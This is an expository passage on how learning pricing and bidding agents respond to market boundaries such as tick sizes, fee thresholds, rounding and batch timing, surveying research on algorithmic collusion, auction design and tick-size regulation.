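# How learning agents exploit price steps, thresholds, rounding and batch timing in markets

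## What a boundary is, and how a learning agent finds one

Computer programs now set many of the prices and bids in electronic markets. Some follow fixed instructions, such as "stay one cent below the cheapest rival". Others learn by trying a price or a bid, recording what it earned, and adjusting. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) cite figures showing that by 2015 more than a third of the vendors in a sample of over 1,600 best-selling Amazon items had automated their pricing. Automated pricing and bidding are also spreading in advertising, electricity, financial trading and public procurement, as Rawat (2026) notes in *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid*.

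Learning agents trade in markets whose rules come in steps. Prices move in cents, fees change at certain volumes, ledgers keep a fixed number of decimals, and orders wait for the next clearing. Economic theory usually treats these markets as smooth and lets a bidder name any non-negative number, although nobody can bid √2 pounds, as Rasooly and Gavidia-Calderon (2020) point out in *The importance of being discrete*. At the edge of a step, a tiny change in what a trader submits can bring a large change in what the trader gets. A program that learns from profit can end up at such an edge without being told about it.

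### From a smooth rule to a stepped one

The economist Leonid Hurwicz defined a mechanism as a game in which participants send messages and a rule set in advance assigns an outcome, according to the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on the theory. A market mechanism is therefore a function that takes bids, prices and orders and returns a list of trades and payments. In a first-price auction, for example, the highest bidder wins and pays what they bid. A bidder who values the item at v and bids b gets v − b if they win and nothing if they lose.

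A simpler mechanism is a shop that sells tokens worth $10 each. A buyer sends any sum of money and receives one tenth of a token per dollar, so every order breaks even. For example, $4.99 buys 0.499 of a token, worth $4.99. Suppose the shop instead rounds each order to the nearest whole token, with halves going up. An order of $4.99 now buys nothing and loses the buyer $4.99, while an order of $5.00 buys a whole token and gains the buyer $5.00. One extra cent improves the buyer's result by $9.99, and anyone who orders exactly $5 doubles their money.

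The half-token mark is a boundary: a point where a mechanism's outcome jumps or changes slope. Boundaries come in four kinds.

- A price step is the gap between neighbouring prices that a market accepts; the accepted prices form the price grid, and the gap is the tick size.
- A threshold is a value at which a rule changes, such as the trading volume that earns a lower fee, and economists call it a notch if the payment itself jumps there and a kink if only the rate changes.
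- A rounding point is a value at which a computed amount flips from one permitted figure to the next, like the half token.
- A batch cut-off or deadline is a moment after which an order counts in a later round, as in a batch auction, which collects orders over a set clearing interval and then clears them together at one price.

### Agents that only try things

Reinforcement learning means learning by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Most of the research on learning agents in markets uses one old and simple version of it, Q-learning, which Watkins proposed in 1989. The agent keeps a table with one number, the Q-value, for each action in each situation. The number estimates what that action will earn, now and later. After taking action a in situation s, the agent sees its reward π and the new situation s′, and revises a single cell of the table:

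new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × highest Q in s′]

Here α, the learning rate, sets how far one experience shifts the estimate, and δ, the discount factor, sets how much future rewards count. The update leaves every other cell unchanged.

An agent that always chose the action with the highest Q-value would keep repeating the first one that worked well, so the designer makes it explore. Usually, the agent acts at random with probability ε and otherwise chooses the action with the highest Q-value. Calvano and colleagues use ε = e^(−βt), which decreases with the number of rounds, t. With their main setting, β = 0.000004, the agent still acts at random 37 percent of the time after 250,000 rounds and just under 2 percent of the time after a million.

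In the token shop, such an agent can order any whole number of dollars up to $20. Today's order has no bearing on tomorrow's, so δ can be zero. Every Q-value starts at zero, and α is 0.15. The first time the agent orders $5, it earns $5, and the Q-value of that order rises to 0.75. A second try raises it to 1.39, and further tries bring it towards 5. An order of $4 loses $4, so its Q-value falls. Once exploration has faded, the agent orders $5 (or $15, which earns just as much) round after round. It has found the boundary without representing it, since its table holds only a Q-value for each order and nothing about tokens, halves or rounding.

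The agent's ignorance can also keep it from finding the boundary. If its first profitable order is $7, which gains $3, and exploration ends early, it may never try $5. If its designer allows only multiples of $10, it can't find the boundary at all. What a Q-learning agent finds depends on its list of actions and its exploration schedule as well as on the market.

*Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos, 2026) restates a theorem that Q-learning converges to the correct table if the agent visits every cell infinitely often, gradually stops exploring, and shrinks its learning rate at a suitable pace. The pricing agents in the literature break these conditions. Their learning rate is constant, and their exploration fades so fast that random trials reach each cell only about 20 times in the main experiment of Calvano and colleagues. Their rivals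 are also learning, so the problem changes while they are solving it. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that Q-learning sellers with bounded experimentation can lock in at any price on a finite grid, competitive or high. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) warns that these methods can settle on a poor policy "without diagnostic indication".

After each round, a variant called synchronous updating computes what every action would have earned, including those the agent did not take, and updates all their Q-values. To do this, the agent must be given the mechanism, or at least a good model of it. In the token shop, the agent would then find the $5 order after one round.

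### Agents that can read the rules

A language-model agent is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, that has a goal, some information and the power to set prices, bid or trade. It can find a boundary without trial and error. If it reads in the rules that the shop rounds to the nearest whole token, it can, in principle, work out the $5 order before spending anything.

*LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) describes a typical setup for an LLM bidder, in which the model receives the scenario and an explanation of the auction, writes a short plan, and then gives a bid in a fixed format. Models given the rules can still bid badly. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) used second-price auctions, where the winner pays the second-highest bid and the best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to you. Values ran from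 $0 to $49. Four models bid too little, by an average of $0.50 for Claude 3.5 Haiku and $5.30 for Gemma 3 27B. Gemma's average error shrank to $0.30 when the price instead rose in steps and the model decided at each step whether to stay in. The researchers picked these old models because they still made mistakes; the more capable models they tried already bid close to the right amount.

Laying out the possible payoffs in the prompt roughly halved the bidding errors, but signs of strategic understanding in the written plans did not increase to match. So a plan that never mentions a boundary is weak evidence that the agent is not using one.

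Formal incentives also don't reliably predict what these agents do. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) had language models report preferences to several allocation procedures. The models reported truthfully considerably more often than human subjects in comparable tests. But they were not always more truthful under a procedure where lying never helps than under one where it sometimes does.

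### What counts as a high price

Much of the evidence about learning agents comes from simulated price competition, and interpreting it requires a benchmark. Suppose two sellers offer similar products and choose their prices at the same time. In a Nash equilibrium, no participant can gain by changing only their own strategy, which here is a price. The one-round Nash price is the equilibrium price when the sellers compete only once. The monopoly price maximises their joint profit.

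In the standard simulation, seller i sells

q_i = exp((a − p_i)/μ) / [exp((a − p_1)/μ) + exp((a − p_2)/μ) + 1]

and earns (p_i − c) × q_i, where a stands for quality, c for unit cost and μ for how different buyers find the two products. With a = 2, c = 1 and μ = 0.25, the one-round Nash price is about 1.473 and the monopoly price about 1.925, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) report in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*. The formula also shows why the monopoly price is hard to hold. If both sellers charge 1.925, either one can cut to about 1.66 and earn 22 percent more in that round, while the other's profit falls by about 40 percent. Repeat the reasoning from each new pair of prices and the sellers slide down to 1.473, where neither has a profitable change left.

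A supracompetitive price is any price above the one-round Nash level. The collusion index measures how far above:

collusion index = (average price − Nash price) / (monopoly price − Nash price)

The index is 0 at the Nash price (1.473) and 1 at the monopoly price (1.925), so an average price of 1.775 gives (1.775 − 1.473)/(1.925 − 1.473), or 0.67. Despite its name, the index measures only the level of prices, not how they reached that level.

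Some researchers, including Calvano and colleagues and Conjeaud and colleagues, use profits instead of prices. The two versions can give quite different scores because profit changes little near the monopoly price. Two sellers who both charge 1.775 score 0.67 on the price version and about 0.87 on the profit version. Figures from different papers therefore need converting before they are compared.

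### The boundary test

A boundary exploit is behaviour whose profit disappears when someone removes a boundary, moves it or makes it finer. We can test for one by changing only the boundary and checking whether the profit disappears. The results of this test are easy to work out in the token shop.

| Rounding rule | Best small order | Profit per order |
|---|---|---|
| No rounding | any | $0 |
| Nearest whole token | $5.00 | $5.00 |
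| Up only from nine tenths of a token | $9.00 | $1.00 |
| Nearest tenth of a token | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Nearest hundredth of a token | $0.05 | $0.05 |
| Always down to a whole token | $10.00 | $0 |

The profit moves with the rounding point, so this is a boundary exploit. In the table, rounding to hundredths reduces the gain to five cents per order, but the agent still doubles its money, and a hundred such orders bring back the original $5. A finer step removes the profit only if orders are limited in number or cost something to send, whereas rounding down removes it entirely.

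The test is harder to run cleanly with learning agents, because a finer price grid also gives them a bigger table to fill. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained pairs of Q-learning sellers on increasingly fine price grids over the same range. The average collusion index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.33 with 50, 0.24 with 100 and 0.23 with 200. Training lasted 2 million steps in every case, but an agent that remembers the last pair of prices has 3,375 cells to fill with 15 prices and 8 million with 200. The fall suggests that most, but not all, of the excess depends on the coarse grid, though it may reflect less experience per cell as much as smaller price steps.

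Calvano and colleagues found a much smaller fall, with a profit index still at 70 percent when agents had 100 prices to choose from. Part of the gap comes from comparing a price index with a profit index, since a price index of 0.24 corresponds to a profit index of about 0.37. Training also differed, because Calvano and colleagues ran their agents until the strategies stopped changing, while the other agents stopped after a fixed number of steps.

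This is a reason to prefer the other two forms of the test where they are available, since shifting the whole grid by half a tick or changing the rule for ties leaves the agent's table the same size. Refining has another weakness, which is that a very fine grid is not always a good approximation of no grid. Rasooly and Gavidia-Calderon found that in an all-pay auction, where losers also pay their bids, even an arbitrarily small step eliminates the symmetric pure-strategy equilibrium of the smooth model.

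### Four things that look similar

Ordinary strategic play also responds to steps. Suppose a bidder in a first-price auction values an item at $10 and expects a rival to bid $6. If bids must be in whole dollars, the bidder offers $7 and gains $3. If cents are allowed, the bidder offers $6.01 and gains $3.99. The finer grid increases the profit, so outbidding by one step is not a boundary exploit. Ties are harder to classify. Suppose both bidders value the item at $10 and bid $9, and a coin toss decides the winner. Each expects to gain 50 cents, and neither can do better, since a bid of $10 wins without profit and a bid of $8 loses. This is a Nash equilibrium, but by the test it is also a boundary exploit, because the profit depends on the grid and the tie rule. With one-cent bids, the corresponding tie is at about $9.99 and is worth half a cent to each bidder. If the auctioneer sells nothing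 in a tie, it is worth nothing.

The boundary test cannot detect a coding bug, which is a mismatch between the rule the designers meant and the rule the software applies. The $5 buyer is using the rules as written if the token shop's published terms specify rounding to the nearest whole token, but is exploiting a bug if the terms specify exact fractions and a programmer rounded by mistake. The order and the profit are the same in both cases, so the only way to tell them apart is to compare the software's behavior with the written rule. In blockchain markets, where a program settles the trades, the deployed code may be the only complete statement of the rules.

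A simulation artefact is a result that comes from how the experimenter coded or trained the agents and has no counterpart in the market. *Artificial Collusion*, a paper in *Management Science*, argues that much of the evidence on Q-learning is an artefact in this sense, because the agents reach collusive equilibria only on timescales irrelevant to a firm's objective and the competitors are all committed to the same algorithm from the same moment.

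Whether a feature of a simulation is an artefact depends on the market being modelled, and timing is a difficult example. Conjeaud and colleagues simulated two Q-learning sellers with no memory of past prices and varied how often they repriced at the same instant. Prices were high when the sellers always moved together and close to competitive when they never did. The researchers' explanation is that while both sellers charge little, the estimated value of a low price falls for both, and if they move together they can both switch to a high price at once. If only one moves, its rival is still charging a low price, and the high price fails. For an online shop that reprices whenever stock runs low, simultaneous moves are an artefact. But in a repeated auction all bidders bid in the same round, and petrol stations in Western Australia must by law change their prices simultaneously once a day.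 In those markets, the same result describes the effect of a real deadline.

Economists call high prices collusion only when a scheme of reward and punishment sustains them, so that each seller keeps its price high because a cut would bring retaliation. The profit depends on how rivals would respond, whereas the $5 buyer in the token shop has no rivals. Outcome data alone often cannot distinguish collusion from behavior that doesn't rely on retaliation. Rawat observes that an algorithm that explores too little, one that stretches a limited budget and one that punishes deviators can all leave an auctioneer with the same shortfall.

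Small excess profits are the hardest to interpret. The 15-price grid used by Calvano and colleagues omits the exact Nash price. Two sellers who settle on the nearest price above it score about 0.12 on the profit index without colluding, and two who settle just below it score about −0.02. An index of 0.12 in that market is therefore no sign of collusion. When the researchers removed their agents' memory, and with it any means of punishing a price cut, the index was only slightly above what the grid alone would produce. Agents with memory averaged 0.85, far more than one misplaced price step can explain.

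## Price steps and bid increments

To undercut a rival, a seller must lower its price by at least one tick. If a tick is a tiny fraction of the price, the cut costs almost nothing, and sellers keep undercutting each other until the price reaches its competitive level. If a tick is a large fraction of the price, even the smallest cut may cost more than the extra sales bring in. Neither seller then cuts its price, and their high price is a Nash equilibrium that would not exist if prices were continuous. Learning agents can settle on this price without punishing undercutting, because undercutting is already unprofitable.

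### Two market makers on a price grid

Cartea, Chang and Penalva (2022), in *Algorithmic Collusion in Electronic Markets*, model market makers, the traders who post prices at which others can buy or sell immediately. Each of I market makers offers to sell one unit at a distance a_i above the mid-price, which lies halfway between the best buying and selling prices. Serving a customer costs nothing, so a_i is also the profit on a trade. Market makers can't charge more than 2 above the mid-price, because less efficient traders are willing to sell at that price.

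The lowest offer usually gets the trade, but not always, since orders reach the exchange with random delays. The chance that market maker i fills the order is

P_i = exp(−μa_i) / [exp(−μa_1) + … + exp(−μa_I)]

and the expected profit is a_i × P_i. The parameter μ sets how much price matters. With μ = 2 and offers of 1 and 2, the lower offer fills 88 percent of the time. As μ grows, the lowest offer takes every trade, as in textbook price competition.

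Suppose first that offers are continuous. A slightly higher offer increases the profit per trade at a proportional rate of 1/a_i and reduces the chance of trading at a rate of μ(1 − P_i). In equilibrium the two rates are equal. When everyone makes the same offer, P_i is 1/I, which gives an equilibrium offer of

a = I / [μ(I − 1)]

provided that this is below 2. For two market makers and μ = 2, it is exactly 1.

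Now suppose that offers must be multiples of a tick ϑ. Two market makers who both offer a expect a/2 each. One who cuts by a tick expects (a − ϑ)/(1 + exp(−μϑ)), and the cut doesn't pay if a is at most 2ϑ/(1 − exp(−μϑ)). The same comparison for a one-tick increase gives a lower limit. For any number of market makers, a common offer on the grid is an equilibrium if it lies between

L* = ϑI / [(I − 1)(exp(μϑ) − 1)] and U* = ϑI / [(I − 1)(1 − exp(−μϑ))]

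The equilibrium range has width U* − L* = ϑI/(I − 1), which depends only on the tick size ϑ and the number of market makers I. With two market makers, the range is two ticks wide. The table gives the range for two market makers and μ = 2.

| Tick size | L* | U* | Equilibrium offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.313 | 2.313 | 1 and 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.582 | 1.582 | 1 and 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.903 | 1.103 | 1 and 1.1 |

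With a tick of 1, it is an equilibrium for both market makers to charge 2, the highest offer the model permits. If one of them cut to 1, its profit per trade would halve while its chance of trading would rise only from 50 to 88 percent, so its expected profit would fall from 1 to 0.88. With a tick of 0.5, this is no longer an equilibrium, because either market maker could raise its expected profit to 1.10 by cutting to 1.5. Both charging 1.5 is an equilibrium, but only narrowly, because a cut to 1 would reduce expected profit from 0.75 to 0.73.

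The profit above the continuous equilibrium therefore shrinks as the tick shrinks, which makes it a boundary exploit. Shifting the grid leads to the same conclusion without changing the number of permitted offers. If the tick stays at 0.5 but the permitted offers move from 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 to 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75, the equilibrium offers become 0.75 and 1.25. The highest equilibrium offer falls from 1.5 to 1.25, and the lowest is below the price under continuous competition.

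A grid can therefore make trading cheaper or more expensive, so Cartea and colleagues split the gap between the observed and the continuous price into two parts. The first, which can be negative, is the lowest equilibrium price on the grid minus the continuous price. The second is the equilibrium price the agents reach minus that lowest equilibrium price.

### Which price the agents reach

The equilibrium an agent reaches depends on how it learns and where it starts. Cartea and colleagues compared five learning rules. Cross learning makes an offer more likely in proportion to the profit it has just earned. EXP3 gives extra weight to profits from offers the agent rarely makes, and frequency-adjusted Q-learning corrects Q-learning in a similar way. The other two are plain Q-learning and its synchronous variant.

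When learning is slow, Cross learning and EXP3 follow, on average, the equation

rate of change of x_k = x_k × (expected profit of offer k − average profit)

where x_k is the probability of making offer k. An offer that earns more than average keeps gaining ground, however rare it is at the start. Cartea and colleagues argue that these two rules always end at a Nash equilibrium of the one-round game, and that frequency-adjusted and synchronous Q-learning do too if they explore little enough. Their proof is for partnership games, which by the usual definition give both players the same payoff in every outcome. Two market makers with different offers earn different amounts, so the simulations are better evidence for this market. Every simulated path of the equation above did end at an equilibrium.

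The agents often settled on an equilibrium above the lowest one. With a tick of 1 and μ = 2, about 76 percent of starting points led to an offer of 1 and 24 percent to an offer of 2, for an average of 1.24. With μ at about 1.39, where the continuous equilibrium is 1.44, only 27 percent led to 1 and 73 percent to 2. Excess profits fell from between 0.2 and 0.3 to about zero as the tick shrank from 1 to 0.1, measured on the profit version of the collusion index, which sets the continuous equilibrium at zero. The agents still seldom chose the lowest equilibrium at the finer tick, but the equilibria were so close together that the choice made little difference.

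Plain Q-learning behaved differently. Its average motion is

rate of change of Q_k = x_k × (expected profit of offer k + δ × highest Q − Q_k)

If the agent almost never makes offer k, then x_k is close to zero and the estimate Q_k stops moving. An agent can therefore keep making a poor offer because its estimate of a better one is out of date. In one outcome with a tick of 1, the first agent is stuck at 2 and the second at 1, and they earn 0.24 and 0.88. The first would earn 0.50 by matching the second, which wouldn't retaliate because it is just as unresponsive. Such a pair of offers isn't a Nash equilibrium, so the limit U* doesn't apply. The Q-learning agents often ended above U*, and their excess profits remained between 0.2 and 0.3 even with fine ticks.

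The training set-up probably contributes to this. Cartea and colleagues started every Q-value close to 1 and used a discount factor of 0.75, so any offer that earns more than 0.25 rises above its starting value once the agent tries it, while untried offers stay near 1. The agents also explored very little, because a lead of 0.05 in Q-value made an offer about 150 times as likely to be chosen. An early success could therefore keep an agent from properly testing other offers.

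In *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets*, Colliard, Foucault and Lovo (2025) had Q-learning market makers price a risky asset. The market makers charged more than the competitive price, and their markup was larger when the profits from each price were noisier. This effect made the markup larger when customers had no private information about the asset than when they did, even though informed customers are the ones who cost market makers money.

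A finer tick also slows learning, because the agent has more offers to compare. In an example from Cartea and colleagues, agents that post an offer every millisecond take about 33 minutes to reach an equilibrium with a tick of 1, and about 8.5 trading days with a tick of 0.1. If the agents start above the equilibrium price, customers overpay until they reach it, so the smallest possible tick isn't necessarily the cheapest for customers. If the agents start below it, customers benefit from the slow learning.

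Onger and Foscari (2026), in *Equilibria and Learning in Competitive Market Making*, study market makers who quote buying and selling prices together. They too find that a grid adds equilibria. They prove, under a regularity condition on the asset's value, that learners with no internal regret approach the continuous equilibrium prices as the tick goes to zero. A learner has no internal regret if it could not have gained on average by replacing one of its quotes with another every time it used that quote. Plain Q-learning is not guaranteed to meet this condition. In simulations, prices moved towards the continuous equilibrium as the tick shrank, but not at every step, since the equilibria can change abruptly with the grid. With a tick of 0.1, for an asset worth between 0 and 1, the gap between the selling and buying prices stayed above its theoretical value.

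Cartea and colleagues call any outcome above the lowest equilibrium on the grid tacit collusion. They argue that an agent that keeps losing trades to a lower offer gradually lowers its own, which works like a punishment. But the agent would also do this if it were only learning which offers are profitable, and no threat is needed to keep the price up at an equilibrium. Chang's research page now lists the paper as *Algorithms and Supracompetitive Prices in Electronic Markets*, a title that fits the result better.

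### One bid step in a first-price auction

The same reasoning applies to auctions, where the temptation is to outbid a rival instead of undercutting one. Suppose two bidders each value an item at 1, bids move in steps of δ, and a coin toss settles ties. If both bid b, each expects to gain (1 − b)/2. A bidder who goes one step higher wins for certain and gains 1 − b − δ. This doesn't pay as long as

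(1 − b)/2 ≥ 1 − b − δ, which means b ≥ 1 − 2δ

When two bidders compete for an item worth 1 and bids move in steps of δ, the lowest equilibrium bid is 1 − 2δ, because a lower bid never wins. With a step of 0.05, that bid is 0.90, and the bidders together keep a tenth of the item's value. With a step of 0.25, it is 0.50, and they keep half. If bids were continuous, competition would leave them nothing.

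A bidder tied at exactly 1 − 2δ is indifferent between keeping its bid and raising it by one step. With a step of 0.05, a tie at 0.90 is worth 0.05, and so is winning outright at 0.95. A tie at 0.95 is a strict equilibrium because each bidder would lose its whole gain, here 0.025, by changing its bid. The same is true of the bidders who tied at $9 for a $10 item.

These figures give a check on experiments with learning bidders. The step alone could explain bids above 1 − 2δ, but something else must contribute to lower bids.

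### Bids far below the bound

In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) had pairs of Q-learning agents bid for an item worth 1 to each of them. The agents could choose from 19 bids, from 0.05 to 0.95, and remembered earlier auctions only through their Q-values. The researchers ran 1,000 experiments of a million auctions each. In second-price auctions, where the winner pays the other agent's bid, the agents ended at 0.95, the one-round Nash equilibrium. In first-price auctions, average revenue was only 0.24.

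The step in these auctions was 0.05, which supports equilibrium bids no lower than 0.90. The step would have to be at least 0.38 for 0.24 to be an equilibrium. So the extra equilibria the grid creates explain very little of the missing revenue.

Banchio and Skrzypacz tested several other explanations:

- A second-price auction has a best bid that doesn't depend on the rival, which might make it easier to learn. But when the winner paid a mixture of the two bids, with most of the weight on the rival's, the agents still reached the competitive outcome, although no such bid exists in that auction.
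- Fewer increases are profitable in a first-price auction. If both agents bid 0.20, any higher bid pays in a second-price auction, but only bids below 0.60 pay in a first-price one. Restricting exploration to neighbouring bids removed most of this difference and left the results almost unchanged.
- Low bids might simply be harder to find in second-price auctions. But agents that started at 0.40 in those auctions still climbed back to the top, given enough exploration.

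The best-supported explanation is the incentive to outbid a rival by one step. Suppose both agents bid 0.20 and gain 0.40 per auction on average. One of them discovers that a bid of 0.25 wins every time and gains 0.75. The other now gains nothing, so its Q-value for 0.20 falls and it tries other bids. Eventually both may bid 0.25, where each gains 0.375. That is less than the 0.40 they each gained by bidding 0.20, and at least one agent still has a high Q-value for 0.20 from when both bid it. The agents therefore drift back down, and the cycle starts again.

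In a second-price auction, the price the winner pays doesn't depend on its own bid, so an agent that outbids its rival has no reason to stay close to the rival's bid, and the two bids don't tend to fall. When the researchers biased the exploration rule towards low bids, second-price auctions also ended below the competitive level. In first-price auctions, bids don't fall all the way to 0.05 because agents exploring from the lowest bids can only move to higher ones, and they rarely return.

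In a run of 100 million auctions, agents that never stopped exploring still cycled among low bids, so stopping exploration too early doesn't explain the result either.

The grid may still affect this cycle in a way the equilibrium calculation doesn't capture. The agents can settle for a while only if they land on the same bid. Two random bids match about 5 percent of the time on a grid of 19 bids, but only about 0.05 percent of the time on a grid of 1,900. A finer grid might therefore disrupt the cycle, although it would also give each agent 100 times as many Q-values to learn.

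Bids rose to the competitive level, even in first-price auctions, when Banchio and Skrzypacz told the agents the lowest bid that would have won. The agents could then update their estimates of every possible bid's value after each auction (synchronous updating). If an agent's rival bids 0.40, the agent can calculate that a bid of 0.30 would have earned nothing, so it stops overvaluing 0.30. Google began giving bidders this information in 2019, when it switched its Ad Manager auctions to the first-price format.

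### Whether better tuning restores competition

The owners of these agents might retune them, since an agent that found the best reply faster would earn more against a slow rival. Conjeaud (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, analyses this as a two-stage game. The owners first choose how often their Q-learning agents explore, and the agents then play a simple game repeatedly. In every equilibrium of the owners' choices, both owners earn strictly more than in the competitive equilibrium of the simple game.

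An agent that never explores earns more than the competitive payoff whether or not its rival explores. If the rival does explore, the agent eventually settles on the competitive action and earns slightly more than the competitive payoff, because the rival sometimes tries less competitive ones. Each owner can therefore secure more than that payoff by switching exploration off, so each must earn more than it in equilibrium. In simulations of a pricing game and a prisoner's dilemma, owners usually chose more exploration than was best for them jointly, which reduced the excess profit but did not remove it.

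The result applies to a first-price auction only if the highest allowed bid is below the item's value. Conjeaud assumes that the most competitive action is a strict Nash equilibrium, and so sets the highest bid one step below the value. If bidders could bid the full value, they would earn nothing in the most competitive outcome and lose nothing by bidding less, so the equilibrium would no longer be strict.

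The theorem's guarantee is also very weak in this auction. With a value of 1 and a step of 0.05, the competitive payoff is 0.025 each. Two bidders who both bid 0.90 gain 0.05 each, so they count as collusive by Conjeaud's standard, although 0.90 is an ordinary equilibrium bid on that grid. With a step of 0.01, the competitive payoff falls to 0.005. The theorem shows that owners' self-interest doesn't restore full competition, but it doesn't determine whether bids will be near 0.90 or near 0.24.

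### Bandits and budgets

Advertisers often use budget pacing, in which software scales bids up or down so that a fixed budget lasts for the planned period. Most don't bid with tables of Q-values. In *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid*, Rawat compares pacing with Q-learning and with contextual bandits, which predict the payoff of each bid from current conditions and explore where the prediction is uncertain. Rawat varied many settings at once, including the number of bidders, the reserve price, the learning rate and the auction format, and measured how strongly each was associated with revenue.

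| Bidding method | Format with higher revenue |
|---|---|
| Q-learning, constant values | almost no difference |
| Q-learning, values that vary and may be related | second-price, by a little |
| Contextual bandits | second-price |
| Budget pacing | first-price |

Banchio and Skrzypacz found a large difference with constant values, unlike the result in the table's top row. This may be because Rawat averages over many settings, which can hide an effect that is large in only some of them. One of those settings is synchronous updating, which Banchio and Skrzypacz found makes first-price auctions competitive. Together, the two studies suggest that first-price auctions are vulnerable to some Q-learning agents, rather than to learning agents in general.

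For agents without budgets, the number of bidders affected revenue more than the auction format did. Moving from the low to the high number of bidders tested changed revenue by about 11 percent of its average under Q-learning with constant values, and by about 29 percent under one of the two bandit methods. For agents that paced their bids to stay within a budget, the tightness of the budget had the largest effect. Based on Rawat's results, an auctioneer who mistook paced bidders' low bids for collusion and switched to second-price auctions would lose revenue.

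### Dealers who avoided odd eighths

Human traders have also profited from wide price steps, including steps they widened themselves. American shares once traded in eighths of a dollar, or 12.5 cents. In 1994, William Christie and Paul Schultz showed that NASDAQ market makers avoided quotes in odd eighths, such as 1/8 and 3/8. Using only even eighths raised the effective tick to 25 cents, which was also the smallest possible gap between a market maker's buying and selling prices.

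Many people took this as evidence of tacit collusion, and Cartea and colleagues describe it as a strong force behind the United States' move to decimal prices. They also cite a 1997 model by Eugene Kandel and Leslie Marx in which a price grid gives dealers several equilibria. In that model, even eighths are a focal point, an obvious choice that each dealer expects the others to make.

The official tick would have allowed narrower quotes, so a fine price grid doesn't guarantee that traders will use all of it. A Q-learning agent is unlikely to find this focal point, because its table treats 1/8 and 2/8 as two unlabelled actions and doesn't record that one is a rounder number.

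### When the tick is too small

The evidence so far seems to favour the smallest tick that agents can handle. The main argument against such a small tick is that it lets traders jump the queue at little cost. Most exchanges fill the best-priced order first and, among orders at the same price, the earliest. A trader who offers to sell a bitcoin at $100,000.00 might wait at the front of the queue for some time, only for a rival to go first by asking one cent less. If this happens often, patient traders have less reason to post offers, and customers find fewer units for sale at good prices.

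*When Bigger is Better* (Dyhrberg, Foley and Svec, 2022) tests the argument in a cryptocurrency market with extremely small ticks. Share markets are poorly suited to this test because their ticks are usually too large for undercutting to be nearly free. When the cryptocurrency exchange increased its ticks, traders undercut each other less and offered larger quantities. Trading costs fell for both small and large orders, and prices became less volatile in the short term.

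A larger study with two of the same authors found a weaker effect. In *Not Too Big, Not Too Small?*, Wu, Foley and Svec (2024) examined 420 tick increases and 434 decreases on cryptocurrency exchanges. The results depended on whether the tick size was already limiting how narrow the gap between the best buying and selling prices could be. When the gap was one tick wide, a larger tick widened it and a smaller one narrowed it, as arithmetic would suggest. The quantity on offer at the best price moved in the same direction as the tick, because a larger tick concentrates orders at fewer prices. When the gap was already several ticks wide, larger ticks tended to narrow it, as the undercutting argument predicts, but smaller ticks had no clear effect. Wu and colleagues conclude that undercutting is one of the weaker ways in which tick size affects a market.

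Evidence from older markets also favours finer ticks where the existing tick is too coarse. Foley, Meling and Ødegaard (2023), in *Tick Size Wars*, studied a period in 2009 when rival exchanges set smaller ticks than the Oslo Stock Exchange. The rivals gained market share immediately, and trading costs fell most for shares whose bid-ask spreads the old tick had kept wide. *Tick Size, Competition for Liquidity Provision, and Price Discovery* reports that a smaller tick in the market for US government bonds increased competition among dealers and was beneficial on balance.

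High-frequency traders, whose programs react within fractions of a second, can profit from either change. *Relative Tick Size and the Trading Environment* (Zhong, O'Hara and Saar, 2019) found that such traders on the New York Stock Exchange earned higher margins as market makers when the tick was large relative to the share price. Where the tick wasn't what kept buying and selling prices apart, larger ticks came with smaller quantities on offer, which the researchers link to more undercutting by fast traders with better information. The opposite happened on the cryptocurrency exchange. The starting tick sizes may explain the difference, since an increase from almost nothing makes undercutting cost something for the first time, whereas share traders already pay a noticeable amount for it.

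Reducing the tick can help fast traders too. According to *What Makes HFTs Tick?*, one reduction led them to accept other traders' offers much more often, frequently at the expense of slower traders. Prices change more often when the tick is smaller, and a fast program can act on each change before others have updated their orders.

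## When learned high prices are collusion and when they come from the set-up

The best-known evidence of collusion between learning agents comes from a simulated market where the price grid alone explains little of the high prices. In the main experiment of Calvano and colleagues, neighbouring prices are about 0.04 apart. A grid this coarse adds one-round equilibria, but the highest price that both sellers charge in any of them is 1.505, just above the continuous Nash price of 1.473. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs of sellers in the same market, the average price was about 1.775.

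High learned prices have two main explanations. The threat of retaliation may keep prices high, which would be collusion. Or the sellers may have stopped exploring before they learned that cutting prices is profitable.

### The forced price cut

In the experiment, two Q-learning sellers set their prices at the same time each round. Each chooses from 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97 and remembers only the two prices from the previous round, so each has 225 possible situations and 3,375 Q-values. The discount factor is 0.95. Every Q-value starts at what that price would earn against a rival that always prices at random. A session ends when neither seller's preferred price in any situation has changed for 100,000 rounds, which usually takes several hundred thousand to a few million rounds.

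Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions, and the profit index averaged 0.85. In 28 percent of sessions both sellers settled on the same price, and in 37 percent they settled on different prices. In the rest, prices cycled, usually every two rounds.

The researchers forced one seller to cut its price for a single round, to the level that would earn it the most in that round. Both sellers then went back to following their tables. If they had both been charging 1.78, the rival cut its own price to about 1.54, almost regardless of how large the forced cut was. Prices usually climbed back within five to seven rounds. The forced cut reduced the first seller's discounted profit by 3 to 4 percent on average and was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases.

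The argument that this is collusion has four premises:

1. Sellers that remember past prices and value future profits learn to charge far more than the one-round Nash price.
2. Sellers without memory or patience, which retaliation cannot deter, learn to charge roughly the competitive price.
3. When one seller cuts its price, the other cuts too, and prices later recover.
4. The other seller's response makes the cut unprofitable.

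Calvano and colleagues conclude that a scheme of reward and punishment keeps prices high. Their first premise, that prices are high, is secure because other researchers have reproduced the result many times. Their other three premises are less well supported.

### Sellers that cannot retaliate

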